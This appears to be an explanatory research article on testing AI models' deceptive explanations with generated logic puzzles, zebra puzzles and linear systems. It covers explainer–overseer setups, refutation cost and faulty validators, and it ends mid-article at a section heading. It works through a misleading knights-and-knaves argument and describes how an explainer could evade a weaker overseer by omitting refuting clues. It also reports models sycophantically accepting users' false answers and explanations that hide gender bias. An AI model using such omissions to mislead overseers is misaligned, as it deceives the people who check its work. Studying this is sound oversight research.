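# Generated puzzles with known answers as tests of deceptive explanation by AI models

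## Why study deceptive explanations on puzzles with known answers

A deceptive explanation is one that a person or AI model gives to make the reader believe something the explainer thinks is false. AI safety researchers study such explanations on logic puzzles, arithmetic tasks and formal proofs. A computer can generate unlimited numbers of these, each with a known answer, so researchers can see immediately when an explanation has led a reader to accept a wrong answer, which is often hard to find out on other tasks.

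Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) note in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, already produce arguments that their users could not have written, such as long derivations and audits of large schedules. Reading such an argument is not enough for a user to know whether to accept its claim. Sometimes the claim is easy to check. A proof assistant can verify a formal proof, for example, and a conference organizer can compare two entries in a timetable. Much other work has no easy check. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives an example from safety research, the question of how relevant a particular experiment is to deciding whether a new model is scheming (secretly pursuing goals of its own). Human experts may disagree about the answer, and splitting the question into smaller ones can leave some that still require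 a contested judgment.

A reader who cannot check an explanation has to go by how it reads. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how this affects 14 AI models acting as judges. Each judge saw an image, a question about it and a proposed answer, with or without an explanation, and had to say whether the answer was right. The researchers used the true answers only for scoring. On average, the judges accepted 57.6% of the wrong answers without an explanation and 70.3% with a short justification. A model had written each justification as a natural case for an answer it had proposed itself, and nobody had designed the justifications to deceive. Arguments built on 41 persuasion techniques had about the same effect. The judges also accepted more of the right answers when they saw an explanation, so their overall accuracy fell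 by less than two points, and accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem. Two of the 14, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, instead rejected more wrong answers when they had an explanation.

The evidence on people is more mixed. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, showed high-school graduates an AI model's answers to problems from a hard engineering entrance exam. Half the answers were wrong. An explanation arguing for the answer raised acceptance of right answers from 60% to 74%, and of wrong answers from 54% to 58%. They conclude that such explanations persuade people whether or not the answer is correct. But each condition had 25 people who judged four wrong answers apiece, so the second rise comes to about four judgments and could easily be chance. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*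 (2026), explanations made people rely on the AI more without making their decisions more accurate. Explanations did help in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), where people answering questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, were right 72.5% of the time with a model's explanation and 48.5% with its prediction alone. But they still recovered from fewer than half of the model's wrong predictions.

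An explainer that has the right answer but argues for a wrong one is a harder case. Zhang and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the correct answers to 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions and told it to defend a wrong option to a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which could challenge it for up to 12 rounds. Haiku accepted 12 of the wrong answers (6.1%). It accepted 18 (9.1%) when Sonnet was also told to keep up a convincing defense against a weaker model, a difference that could be noise.

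Those reassuring figures probably depend on how much Haiku knew. In runs on the same questions with no instruction to deceive, Haiku accepted 7 of Sonnet's 47 wrong answers (15%), perhaps because questions the larger model gets wrong tend to be hard for the smaller one too. On a harder exam, Haiku accepted 32% of Sonnet's wrong first answers and only 25% of its right ones, so its acceptance was no longer a sign that an answer was right.

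### Explainer, overseer and answer key

In these experiments, a model or person called the explainer gives an answer and argues for it. A weaker model or person, the overseer, reads the explanation and must accept or reject the answer. The experimenter knows the correct answer, called the answer key, from how the computer built the task or from running a solver on it, and hides it from the overseer. The explainer may see the key, as Sonnet did. Some studies call the explainer a prover or consultant and the overseer a verifier or judge.

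The basic measurement is the false-acceptance rate, the share of wrong answers that the overseer accepts after reading the explanation. It has to be read alongside the acceptance rate for right answers, because a useless overseer that rejects everything would get a perfect score of zero.

A persuasive explanation of a wrong answer may be an honest mistake rather than deception. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, a test that puts models under pressure to lie, distinguish mistakes from lies by comparing what a model states, what it believes and what is true. A model is inaccurate when its belief is false, and it lies when it states something that differs from its belief and intends the receiver to accept it. By "belief" they mean only the answer the model gives consistently when nothing pushes it to lie.

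Philosophers distinguish people's lies from their errors in the same way. *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008) gives the example of a man who says that the enemy has weapons of mass destruction. If he believes it, he is not lying, even if the enemy has none. A lie can also turn out to be true. In Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner names what he thinks is a false hiding place for his comrade, but the comrade happens to be there.

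A rationalization is an explanation written to fit an answer that the explainer reached in some other way. In faithful reasoning, by contrast, the model's answer depends on the reasoning it writes. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 which of two candidates was better qualified for a nursing job. The model preferred the woman in 74% of trials. When the researchers swapped the candidates' genders and changed nothing else, it still preferred the woman, now the other candidate, in 70%. Its explanations cited age, traits and skills, but never gender.

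A rationalized answer can be correct. In *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026) deliberately trained a model to rationalize by putting the correct answer in the prompt of each generated task and having the model write out the reasoning anyway. A model can also reach a wrong answer and faithfully explain how it got there, as *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes.

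A deceptive explanation is usually also a rationalization, because the explainer has to argue backwards from an answer it did not reach. It differs from other rationalizations in that the explainer believes the answer is false.

| Case | Is the answer right? | Does the explainer believe it? | Did the written reasoning produce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and right | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Honest and mistaken | No | Yes | Yes |
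| Rationalized | Either | Yes, or it has no settled view | No |
| Deceptive | No, in these tests | No | No |

To tell deception from error, a puzzle experiment needs a definition of deception that depends on what the model believes and intends. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) requires a deliberate attempt to create a belief that the model itself considers false, which is the condition psychologists use for people. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey, sets intentions aside and counts as deception any signal that leads the receiver into false beliefs and into actions that benefit the system. Researchers can apply this definition without establishing what a model believes, but an explainer rewarded for every acceptance would then count as deceptive whenever it made an honest mistake and convinced someone.

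### A worked puzzle

The logician Raymond Smullyan set many of his puzzles on an imaginary island. Every inhabitant is either a knight, who always makes true statements, or a knave, who always makes false ones, according to *Situated Modeling of Epistemic Puzzles*. The following puzzle, from *Rewarding Novel Deductions* (Ali, Wang and colleagues, 2026), has three inhabitants.

- A says: "B is a knave."
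- B says: "A and C are of the same type."
- C says: "A is a knight."

If C is a knight, C's statement is true and A is also a knight. If C is a knave, the statement is false and A is also a knave. Either way, A and C are the same type, as B says, so B is a knight. A called B a knave, which is false, so A is a knave, and so is C. The only solution is that A and C are knaves and B is a knight.

Now suppose that an explainer wants the overseer to believe that A is a knight. It could argue like this:

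> Suppose A is a knight. Then A's statement is true, so B is a knave. B's claim is therefore false, so A and C are of different types, and C is a knave. Everything fits, so A is a knight.

Each deduction up to "C is a knave" is valid. If A is a knight, A's statement makes B a knave, and if B is a knave, B's statement means that A and C are of different types. But the argument omits a check of C's statement. C said that A is a knight, which is true on this assumption, so a knave could not have said it. An overseer who knows that the puzzle has exactly one solution and sees an assignment that seems to fit has good reason to stop reading there.

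The misleading explanation in this example is uncomfortably close to an honest proof. Ali and colleagues' printed solution also starts by supposing that A is a knight, and derives in the same way that B and C are knaves. It then checks C's statement, finds a contradiction and rejects the supposition. The misleading version skips that check and falsely claims that everything fits.

An explainer could even drop those two words and let the reader supply them. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) points out that one can deceive by leaving information out, without saying anything false. Here the conclusion is still false, but the explainer persuades the reader of it through true conditional statements and an omission.

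Legibility, meaning how easily a reader weaker than the explainer can check an explanation, does not help much either. Each deduction in the misleading argument is easy to check, so an overseer who checks them one at a time will accept them all. To refute the claim that A is a knight, the overseer has to combine all three statements, because any two of them are compatible with it. The puzzle's refutation cost for this claim, the smallest number of clues that together contradict it, is therefore three.

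### Why the overseer gets no solver

An obvious objection to this kind of study is that overseers could find the answers without the explanations. A solver, a program that works out whether a set of logical constraints can all hold at once, solves this puzzle almost instantly. An overseer with a solver would not need the explanation and would have no reason to be fooled by it, so measuring how well overseers judge such explanations may seem pointless.

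Experimenters use puzzles with known answers to stand in for questions whose answers nobody can look up. The reasoning goes back to sandwiching, an approach the researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) turned it into an experimental design in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. They choose a task on which a model is more capable than ordinary participants and less capable than experts. The participants must get reliable answers out of the model without help from the experts, including anything the experts have written. The experts take part only at the end, when they score the result.

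This puts the participants in the position people will be in when models outperform every available expert, except that someone can still find out whether the participants were fooled. Bowman and colleagues also allow a dataset's existing labels to replace the experts. In a puzzle experiment, a solver's output serves the same purpose.

The design only works if the overseer is weaker than the model. In each of Bowman and colleagues' two tasks, one of the five participants did far better unaided than the rest (84% against 57% on exam questions, for instance) and also beat the model. They left both participants out of the results. Palod and colleagues chose their participants on the same grounds, because people who can work out the answer themselves may ignore the explanation, and then the study measures nothing about it.

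Taking away the solver is necessary but may not be enough, because the overseer might still solve a small puzzle by hand. Three islanders can be knights or knaves in only eight combinations, which a patient person can try one by one. Eight islanders, the most in Ali and colleagues' puzzles, have 256. The experimenter has to match the puzzle's difficulty to the overseer's ability and check that the overseer does badly without help.

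A harder objection to answer is that skill at catching false explanations of puzzles may not carry over to settings such as medical advice. An overseer without a solver lacks computation, whereas a patient reading a model's medical advice lacks knowledge. Puzzle experiments alone cannot show whether the skill carries over.

### What the answer key settles

Comparing the explainer's claim with the answer key shows whether the claim is true. Researchers can also use a solver to check the explanation's steps separately. Ali and colleagues call a step valid if the puzzle's clues and rules imply it and are consistent with it, and contradictory if adding it to what is already established leaves no possible solution.

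The two verdicts can differ. Chen, Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries*, train a model with a reward of 1 when the answer is right and a formal prover confirms every step, and 0.3 when the answer is right but some step fails. They also warn that an argument can pass every check and still be unsound, because the propositions sent to the prover may not cover all the reasoning. The skipped statement in the knights-and-knaves argument is such a gap.

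A solver can check a step correctly only if the step includes any assumption it depends on. For example, "If A is a knight, B is a knave" follows from A's statement, but "B is a knave" alone contradicts the puzzle. An experimenter who leaves out the assumption will mark both the honest proof by contradiction and the misleading one as full of errors.

This checking cannot show what the explainer believed or intended. The same misleading argument could have come from a small model that forgot to test C's statement, a model that found "A is a knight" in its prompt and filled in some reasoning, or a model that had solved the puzzle and wanted the overseer to get it wrong. An honest mistake is plausible. *Liar, Liar, Logical Mire* (2024) found that when the better models of that time failed on knights-and-knaves puzzles, the error was mostly in working out what a false statement implies, and this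 argument goes wrong at a knave's statement. Current models make fewer such errors, but the best small model that Ali and colleagues trained for these puzzles still missed about 7% of them.

Under the grading instructions in *Confidently Deceptive* (2026), ordinary reasoning errors don't count as deception, and a contradiction alone is not enough evidence of it. The additional evidence has to come from a belief check, which separately measures what the explainer believes when it has no incentive to mislead.

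## Generating puzzles and measuring how hard a false answer is to refute

An experiment on deceptive explanation needs many puzzles with correct answer keys, along with false answers that the overseer can't rule out at a glance. A computer program can generate both if the experimenter checks its output.

### Building a puzzle from its solution

The easiest way to get a correct key is to choose the solution first and write the puzzle around it. Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, did this to study sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to give in when a user insists on something. They used zebra puzzles, in which each house in a row has an occupant with a nationality, a pet, a job and so on, and the clues link these attributes. They built and checked each puzzle in five steps:

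1. The program draws a random solution, giving every house one value of each attribute.
2. It adds clues that are true of this solution (the Swede lives in the white house, say) until no other solution fits.
3. It deletes every clue that the puzzle can lose without gaining a second solution.
4. It writes the remaining clues out in English.
5. A separate checker translates the English back into logic, without using the program's own record of the puzzle. It confirms that exactly one solution exists, that the answer key agrees with it, and that the wrong answer chosen for the experiment does not.

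A puzzle generated from a solution has at least that one, but it takes a solver to show that there are no others, because the number of clues is a poor guide. According to *Sudoku Grids That Require Many Clues* (2026), a Sudoku can have a unique solution with only 17 of its 81 cells given. *How Many Clues To Give?* (2023) notes that a grid with 77 given cells can still have several solutions. Published puzzles can also lack a unique solution. *Solving Logic Grid Puzzles with an Algorithm that Imitates Human Behavior* (2019) reports that seven of 76 puzzles from a website had more than one solution, and that another six had a single solution only if the reader also used facts from the introductory story.

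A puzzle with a second solution missing from the answer key would corrupt the results of a deception experiment. If an explainer argued correctly for that solution, the experimenter would record a deceptive explanation and a fooled overseer, even though the overseer was right to accept the argument.

Deleting redundant clues can make a false answer harder to refute, and never makes it easier, because any deleted clue might have contradicted it. The knights-and-knaves puzzle about A, B and C has no redundant clues. A calls B a knave, B says that A and C are of the same type, and C calls A a knight. Removing any one of these statements allows another solution. Without A's statement, all three could be knights. Without B's, A and C could be knights and B a knave. Without C's, A could be a knight and the other two knaves.

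The fifth step catches differences between the puzzle in the program's memory and the puzzle on the page. In *Reasoning Core*, Sileo, Lacombe and Kachler (2026) found such a difference in an optional mode of a liar puzzle from SynLogic, a public collection of puzzle generators. To produce a false version of "at least one person tells the truth", the program wrote "at least one person lies". But both sentences are true of a group with one truthful person and one liar, so the program could compute its answer key from a different puzzle than the one it displayed.

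Translating the text back can't reveal wording that a reader would take differently from the checker. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling the Scaling Logic*, deal with this by having other AI agents solve each puzzle from its text alone. They describe a family of puzzles as a pair of programs, a generator and a validator. The generator produces the text of a puzzle x together with a hidden record of its structure. The validator V takes a candidate answer a and compares it with the answer that a solver S computes from the hidden record:

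V(x, a) = 1 if a is equivalent to S(hidden record of x), and 0 otherwise.

Many papers call this program a verifier. It grades only the final answer, and the overseer sees neither its verdict nor the hidden record.

Since any one solver may contain a bug, Liu, Wu and colleagues have AI agents write several independently and take the majority answer as the key. Five reviewing agents then receive only the puzzle's text and write their own code to solve it, and at least three must reach the same answer as the key. In a sample of 100 puzzle families written by AI, the solvers agreed on 93, but only 55 passed this blind review. Agreement among solvers that all read the same hidden record is therefore weak evidence that the text is sound. Of the 44 failures the researchers could attribute, half came from bugs, three from ambiguous wording, and the rest from a category that combined unsolvable puzzles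 with other problems. Rejected families tended to be harder, so some may have failed only because they were too hard for the reviewers, and a test of explanations needs hard puzzles.

### Choosing a family of puzzles

Knights and knaves is the simplest family to write down. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, express a puzzle with N islanders as one formula:

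(B₁ ⇔ S₁) ∧ (B₂ ⇔ S₂) ∧ … ∧ (B_N ⇔ S_N)

B₁ stands for "islander 1 is a knight" and S₁ for what islander 1 says. ⇔ means the two sides are both true or both false, and ∧ means "and". An assignment of types solves the puzzle if it makes the whole formula true. For the example puzzle, the three parts of the formula are A ⇔ not B, B ⇔ (A ⇔ C), and C ⇔ A.

The program gives each islander a random statement without choosing a solution first. A solver then keeps the puzzles that have exactly one solution, which is about 30% of those with eight islanders. There are roughly 10²⁴ eight-islander puzzles of this kind, but so few two-islander puzzles that the training set could include only 200.

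In a linear system, each clue is an equation. Yang and colleagues generated systems with four, six or eight unknowns by drawing random coefficients and a random integer solution, then computing the right-hand sides. For the wrong answer, they changed each value in the solution by one or two. Solving eight equations means eliminating the unknowns one after another, but anyone can test a proposed solution by substituting it into a single equation. In one of their systems, the first equation is 5x + y + 3z + 5w = −5. The wrong answer x = 2, y = −7, z = 4, w = −3 makes the left-hand side 0 instead of −5.

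| Family | What one clue is | Refuting a complete wrong answer | Refuting a wrong answer about one part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and knaves | One islander's statement | One clue is enough | From one statement up to all of them |
| Zebra puzzles | A sentence linking two attributes, or an attribute and a position | One clue is enough | From 1 to 16 clues in the puzzles of Yang and colleagues |
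| Sudoku | A digit already in the grid | A given digit or a rule | Depends on how one counts the rules |
| Linear systems | An equation | One equation is nearly always enough | Usually all the equations |

Experimenters can use existing generators. *Reasoning Gym* (Stojanovski, Stanley et al., 2025) provides more than 100, with validators, covering algebra, graphs, logic, games and other areas. Each has settings for difficulty, such as the number of nodes in a graph, and separate settings for presentation, such as the names of variables. *Reasoning Core* adds 50 more, including some that produce formal proofs.

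Difficulty settings matter because the explainer should be able to solve the puzzles and the overseer should not. One model could fill both roles if it were allowed extended reasoning, in which it works through a problem before answering, only when it explains. Sileo and colleagues ran DeepSeek V4 Flash on their 50 tasks with and without extended reasoning. It scored at least 0.90 out of 1 on 18 tasks with reasoning, and averaged 0.61 on the same tasks without it. On another 18 tasks it stayed below 0.75 even with reasoning. An experimenter could use the tasks with the widest gap between the two scores.

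### Faults in generated puzzles

Stojanovski and colleagues require that a program can check every answer without human judgment, but the program may still be wrong. Sileo and colleagues used AI models to search for errors in Reasoning Gym and SynLogic, then reproduced the suspected faults by hand. In the versions they examined, they confirmed serious defects in 13 of Reasoning Gym's 105 tasks and in nine of SynLogic's generators.

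SynLogic's version of Futoshiki, a number puzzle with "greater than" and "less than" signs between cells, chose each sign at random, regardless of the numbers on either side. With four signs, only one answer key in 16 would be expected to satisfy its own puzzle. In a Reasoning Gym task about whether a pattern in Conway's Game of Life will stop changing, the validator gave full marks to any non-empty answer, including nonsense. Another task marked some invalid syllogisms as valid.

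An error like the last would be especially harmful in a study of explanations, because overseers would be marked wrong for rejecting an invalid argument and right for accepting it.

*Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) reports controlled tests of faulty validators for mathematics, code and structured commands. Realistic bugs made the validators accept whole groups of wrong answers, and simple search or learning procedures found those groups and earned high rewards with few correct answers. The paper recommends testing a validator on many wrong and malformed answers before training begins. It also recommends comparing a lenient version with a strict one and inspecting the cases where they differ. An explainer trained against a faulty validator could learn to exploit the bug, and the experimenter might mistake the results for deception.

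Sileo and colleagues give a checklist for such problems. Four of its checks matter for deception experiments:

- **Agreement.** If strong models consistently disagree with the key, a person should look for a contradiction between the puzzle, the key and the validator.
- **Uniqueness.** If several answers are correct, the validator must accept them all, or the puzzle must include a rule that picks one.
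- **Shortcuts.** A simple guesser that uses only the most common answer, the wording or the length of the puzzle should do no better than chance.
- **Rejection.** The validator must give no credit for wrong labels, malformed answers or slightly altered correct ones.

The experimenter has to take extra care to avoid shortcuts when adding false claims to the puzzles. For example, if the true claims mostly concerned the first house and the false ones the last, an overseer could learn to tell them apart without reading the clues or the explanation. The experimenter can test for this by showing a model only the claims and checking whether it can guess which are true at a rate better than chance.

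#### Puzzles the model already knows

Well-known puzzles carry a different risk, because a model may recite a solution it has memorized. In *Phantom Recall*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) took 25 classic riddles and logic puzzles and wrote 149 variants with small changes that altered the answer. Leading models solved the originals almost perfectly. On the variants, OpenAI's o3 did best with 59.7% right, and GPT-4o got 29.5%. The models often gave the original puzzle's solution although it no longer fitted. The models tested all date from May 2025 or earlier, and newer ones would probably do better.

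An explainer that mistakes one puzzle for another can recite a memorized solution that argues fluently and confidently for a wrong answer, which looks a lot like a deceptive explanation. An overseer that already knows a puzzle can reject false answers from memory, so it will seem good at judging explanations even if it isn't.

Stojanovski and colleagues write that generating fresh puzzles eliminates concerns about memorization, because no two are identical. That is too strong. Two-islander puzzles soon run out, and a model can also memorize a puzzle so loosely that it fails on a close relative. Xie and colleagues measured this with a memorization score:

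memorization score = (puzzles solved − puzzles still solved after small changes) / all puzzles

They trained Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o mini on generated knights-and-knaves puzzles. On eight-islander puzzles from the training set, the score reached about 50% for some changes to the puzzles. When they swapped the roles, so that knights lied and knaves told the truth, the trained models got almost nothing right. Training also improved the models' results on new puzzles, including ones with more or fewer islanders, so the models had learned some logic as well as some answers.

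Reasoning Gym's makers intended it for training, so a current model may have practiced on thousands of puzzles from the generator an experimenter picks. That does no harm if the experimenter only needs an explainer that can solve the puzzles, but it could make a supposedly weak overseer much stronger than expected. Experimenters can account for this by measuring the overseer's unaided accuracy on the exact puzzles in the experiment and on slightly altered copies.

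### Asking about part of the solution

Suppose an explainer claims to have solved a whole zebra puzzle and shows the completed grid. The overseer can check the grid against each clue without reading the explanation. A wrong grid must break at least one clue or rule, because the puzzle has only one solution.

This check isn't possible when the question is about only one part of the solution. In one of Yang and colleagues' puzzles, with three houses and five clues, the question is which pet the Dane owns. The right answer is the cat and the false one is the dog. An overseer who hears only "the dog" can't compare it directly with most of the clues, and has to work out what it implies for the rest of the grid.

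Linear systems change in the same way. If the explainer gives false values for every unknown, they usually fail in the first equation the overseer tries. If it gives a false value only for x in a system with four unknowns, any three of the equations can usually still be solved for the other three unknowns. The overseer generally needs all four equations to find the contradiction, or fewer if the puzzle promises whole numbers.

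Right answers also become harder to confirm. To confirm that A is a knave in the example puzzle, the overseer has to use all three statements to rule out that A is a knight. In a zebra puzzle with seven pets, confirming one owner means ruling out six others. So an overseer who can't do this work has to rely on the explanation, whether or not it is honest.

A guess about one islander is right half the time. A zebra puzzle with seven houses has seven possible answers, so lucky guesses are rarer and the experimenter can choose among several false claims.

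The experimenter also has to decide whether the explainer may show a complete solution as part of its explanation. An honest explainer can always show one, and an overseer who knows that the solution is unique can then check it clue by clue. Any grid that contains the false answer breaks a clue or a rule, so a deceptive explainer has no valid solution to show. The misleading argument that A is a knight gives a type for all three islanders, and C's statement alone rules that combination out, so a shrewder explainer would not have mentioned C.

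### Refutation cost

Refutation cost puts a number on how much of a puzzle the overseer has to combine. Let C be the set of clues and a the false claim. A set of statements is unsatisfiable if no assignment makes all of them true. Yang and colleagues define the cost as the size of the smallest set of clues S that is unsatisfiable together with the claim:

min_k(a) = min { |S| : S ⊆ C and S ∪ {a} is unsatisfiable }

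The rules of the puzzle, such as that each pet lives in exactly one house, always apply and don't count as clues.

The example puzzle has three false claims about single islanders:

| False claim | Smallest set of statements that contradicts it | min_k |
|---|---|---|
| A is a knight | A's, B's and C's | 3 |
| B is a knave | B's and C's | 2 |
| C is a knight | A's and B's | 2 |

Suppose B is a knave. Then B lied about A and C being of the same type, so one of them is a knight and the other a knave. But C calls A a knight, which is possible only if they are of the same type. The overseer can therefore rule out that B is a knave using only B's and C's statements.

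If C is a knight, B's claim that A and C are of the same type amounts to saying that A is a knight, so B is a knight exactly when A is. But A calls B a knave, which means that exactly one of them is a knight. This is a contradiction, so two statements are again enough to refute the answer that C is a knight.

Refuting the claim that A is a knight requires all three, although C's statement makes it equivalent to the claim that C is a knight. How hard a false answer is to refute therefore depends on the specific claim, and can vary within the same puzzle.

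Constraint researchers used the same idea earlier to explain puzzles to people. *Using Small MUSes to Explain How to Solve Pen and Paper Puzzles* (Espasa, Gent and colleagues, 2021) describes Demystify, a program they built to show why a cell can't hold a certain value. It assumes that the cell does hold that value, then searches for a small set of constraints that can't all be true under that assumption. It presents the deduction with the smallest set first, on the assumption that fewer constraints are easier to follow. Its solving steps matched those in guides by expert puzzlers 89% of the time on average. This suggests that small sets resemble human reasoning, but the match doesn't measure how often people would miss a contradiction of a given size.

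The measure also has a weakness, because the size of the set depends on how one divides a puzzle into constraints. Sudoku requires nine different digits in every row. If that counts as one constraint, easy and difficult deductions within a row all have size one. If one divides it into statements that two particular cells can't both hold a particular digit, some very easy deductions require enormous sets, such as noticing that a digit has only one cell left to go in. Espasa and colleagues had to add a separate constraint that at least one cell holds each digit before the sizes made sense.

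Two false answers with a min_k of four, one in a zebra puzzle and one in a Sudoku, are not necessarily equally hard to refute. Even within one puzzle family, min_k counts only the clues in the smallest refutation. It doesn't measure how many steps it takes to combine those clues or how hard they are to find among the others.

### Certifying the number

Finding the smallest contradictory set is a hard computational problem. Standard tools return a set that stops being contradictory if any constraint is removed, but the puzzle may contain a smaller one. Espasa and colleagues found that a common method often returned sets much larger than necessary. An experimenter who relied on such a tool could believe that a claim takes 12 clues to refute when four are enough.

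Yang and colleagues therefore give each puzzle a certificate that min_k is the smallest number of clues needed to contradict the claim. It consists of a set of min_k clues that contradicts the claim and a proof that no smaller set does.

For the claim that A is a knight, the first side is the contradiction among all three statements. For the second, it is enough to show that each pair is compatible with the claim:

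- A's and B's statements allow A to be a knight and B and C knaves.
- A's and C's statements allow A and C to be knights and B a knave.
- B's and C's statements allow all three to be knights.

Single statements need no separate check, because any assignment that satisfies a pair satisfies each of its members.

The same method works for small zebra puzzles. For the puzzle about the Dane's pet, which has a refutation cost of four, the solver checked all ten sets of three clues. The number of sets grows very quickly as puzzles get larger. Some six-house puzzles required more than 11 million checks, and a seven-house puzzle with 32 clues and a refutation cost of 16 has over 500 million sets of 15 clues.

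For these largest puzzles, Yang and colleagues use correction sets. A correction set is a group of clues whose removal makes all the remaining clues compatible with the false claim. Any refutation must include at least one clue from every correction set, since otherwise all its clues would be compatible with the claim. If no group of 15 clues includes a member of every correction set, every refutation needs at least 16 clues.

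In the example puzzle, removing any one statement makes the other two compatible with A being a knight, so each statement is a correction set by itself. A refutation must include a member of each correction set, so it needs at least three statements.

They also computed how hard the claims were to refute with two different solvers, which agreed on all 6,854 claims tested from random puzzles with six or seven houses.

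### Refutation cost and giving in to a user

After certifying how hard the false answers are to refute, Yang and colleagues tested whether that difficulty predicts when a model accepts one. They asked eight models 200 questions each with extended reasoning switched off, and later reran two of the models at maximum reasoning. The model first answered without any pressure. The user then pushed a particular answer over three more messages, and if the question had an answer key, the pushed answer was wrong. Two AI judges graded every reply. Three people also graded 120 replies on which the judges agreed, and their majority verdict matched the judges' in 118. The main result is the share of conversations that ended with the model endorsing the pushed answer, excluding those where it had given that answer before the user pushed it.

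Twelve zebra puzzles each came with a shallow and a deep question about the same set of clues. Refuting the false answer took one clue for the shallow question and 4, 8, 12 or 16 for the deep one. Models ended up accepting the false answer in 6.4% of conversations when one clue refuted it, and in 48.0% when 12 or 16 were needed. Every model accepted the false answer more often on the deep questions, by between 7.3 and 43.1 percentage points.

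Acceptance of false answers rose at different depths for different models. GLM-5.2 accepted 13.2% of false answers at four clues and 66.7% at eight. Claude Sonnet 5 stayed near zero up to eight clues and reached 29.7% at twelve. When models rejected a false answer at low depth, they often quoted the clue that contradicted the user.

Part of the rise may come from the size of the puzzle rather than refutation cost, because all the puzzles with a refutation cost of four had three houses and all those with a refutation cost of 16 had seven. Comparing the two questions about the same puzzle rules out size, but the clue that refutes a shallow false answer also gives the right one, so shallow questions are easier to solve as well.

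The linear systems help here because they are hard to solve and easy to check. Pooling Yang and colleagues' figures for the eight models gives an acceptance rate of about 6%, roughly the same as for shallow puzzle questions. GPT-5.6 Luna solved none of the systems without reasoning. It gave in at some point in 27.6% of conversations, but accepted the user's answer at the end in only 1.2%. The low final rates suggest that being able to check an answer protects a model that can't find the right one.

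#### Models that can solve the puzzle

Yang and colleagues also separated the puzzles a model could solve from those it couldn't, based on its unpressured answers in the other 12 conversations about the same question. A puzzle counted as solvable if the model was right at least 80% of the time, and as unsolvable if it was right at most 20% of the time. On deep questions, models gave in during 3.5% of conversations about solvable puzzles (11 of 310) and 35.5% of those about unsolvable ones (114 of 321).

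Giving the right answer at first did little on its own to stop a model from accepting a false one. When a model first answered correctly, presumably by luck, on a puzzle it usually got wrong, it accepted the false answer in 27 of 70 conversations (38.6%), about as often as when it started with a wrong answer (34.7%). Most of these concessions are therefore hard to describe as a model abandoning something it knew in order to please the user, since it had no way of checking the answer and the user sounded sure.

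Maximum reasoning removed the effect in both models tested. Claude Sonnet 5's acceptance of false answers to deep questions fell from 19.2% to 0%, and GPT-5.6 Luna's fell from 12.5% to 0%. At this setting, neither model accepted any false answers on shallow questions or linear systems. Luna's accuracy on deep questions without pressure rose from 24.4% to 98.1%.

The improvement for Claude Sonnet 5 is somewhat smaller than it looks. The researchers left out some of its replies to 14 questions, mostly about the largest puzzles and systems, because they exceeded the length limit. In directly comparable conversations, its acceptance rate fell by 7.8 points. Still, anyone who wants to use a strong model as an overseer will need harder puzzles or will have to limit the model's reasoning.

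#### Questions without an answer key

Of the study's 200 questions, 150 concerned facts or had no correct answer. The table gives the acceptance rate for each main type of question, with reasoning off.

| Type of question | Example | Pushed answer accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Established fact | The boiling point of water | 1.3% |
| Puzzle, shallow question | One clue refutes the false answer | 6.4% |
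| Puzzle, deep question | 4 to 16 clues needed | 29.7% |
| Unknown quantity | The exact number of stars in a certain galaxy | 8.0% |
| Contested policy | Abortion law | 13.1% |
| Personal choice | A warm bath or a slow walk this evening | 77.0% |

If acceptance depended only on how hard a claim is to check, it would be high for all of the last three kinds, which nobody can check. Yang and colleagues attribute the low rates for unknown quantities and policy to training, which discourages models from inventing facts and taking political sides. The large differences between models fit this explanation. On contested policy, Grok 4.3 endorsed the user's position in 0.4% of conversations and DeepSeek V4 Flash in 51.4%. On unknown quantities, rates ranged from 0% to 35.6%.

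The figure for personal choices is not an error rate, because agreeing that someone should take a bath, for example, is not a mistake. It ranged from 38.6% for Grok 4.3 to 99.5% for Gemini 3 Flash. Maximum reasoning lowered it from 44.2% to 25.2% for Claude Sonnet 5 but left it almost unchanged for GPT-5.6 Luna, at about 90%. Reasoning had a consistent effect only where the model could work out the answer.

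#### A bare claim, with no explanation

The users in this study repeated the false answer without ever giving an argument for it from the clues. The first push began "Hmm, I'm actually pretty sure the answer is X", and the next two were more insistent. In 12 of the 13 versions, the user added a sentence of pressure, such as a claim to expertise, an ultimatum or an expression of despair. These additions didn't help. Across all questions, plain repetition succeeded in 15.0% of conversations, compared with 12.9% for fallacies such as the appeal to expertise and 13.2% for emotional appeals. When models gave in, they did so after the first push 84% of the time.

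The 48.0% for the deepest questions is thus a rate of false acceptance without any explanation, so it is a useful baseline. If an overseer accepts half of the false answers after reading deceptive explanations, an experimenter can't attribute this to the explanations until they have measured, in another run, how many it accepts when the explainer only states the answer.

An explanation could raise or lower that number. It might bring together the clues that refute the claim, so the overseer doesn't have to find them. But a careful explainer can avoid this. If a false claim takes 16 clues to refute, any 15 of them are compatible with it, so the explainer can discuss those 15 accurately without reaching a contradiction.

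## Obtaining deceptive explanations and telling them from mistakes

Once an experimenter has a false answer that is hard to refute, they need an explainer that argues for it while judging it false. Getting a model to argue for a wrong answer is easy, but showing that the model judged the answer wrong is much harder. The early studies drew their conclusions without showing this.

### Ways to make a model mislead

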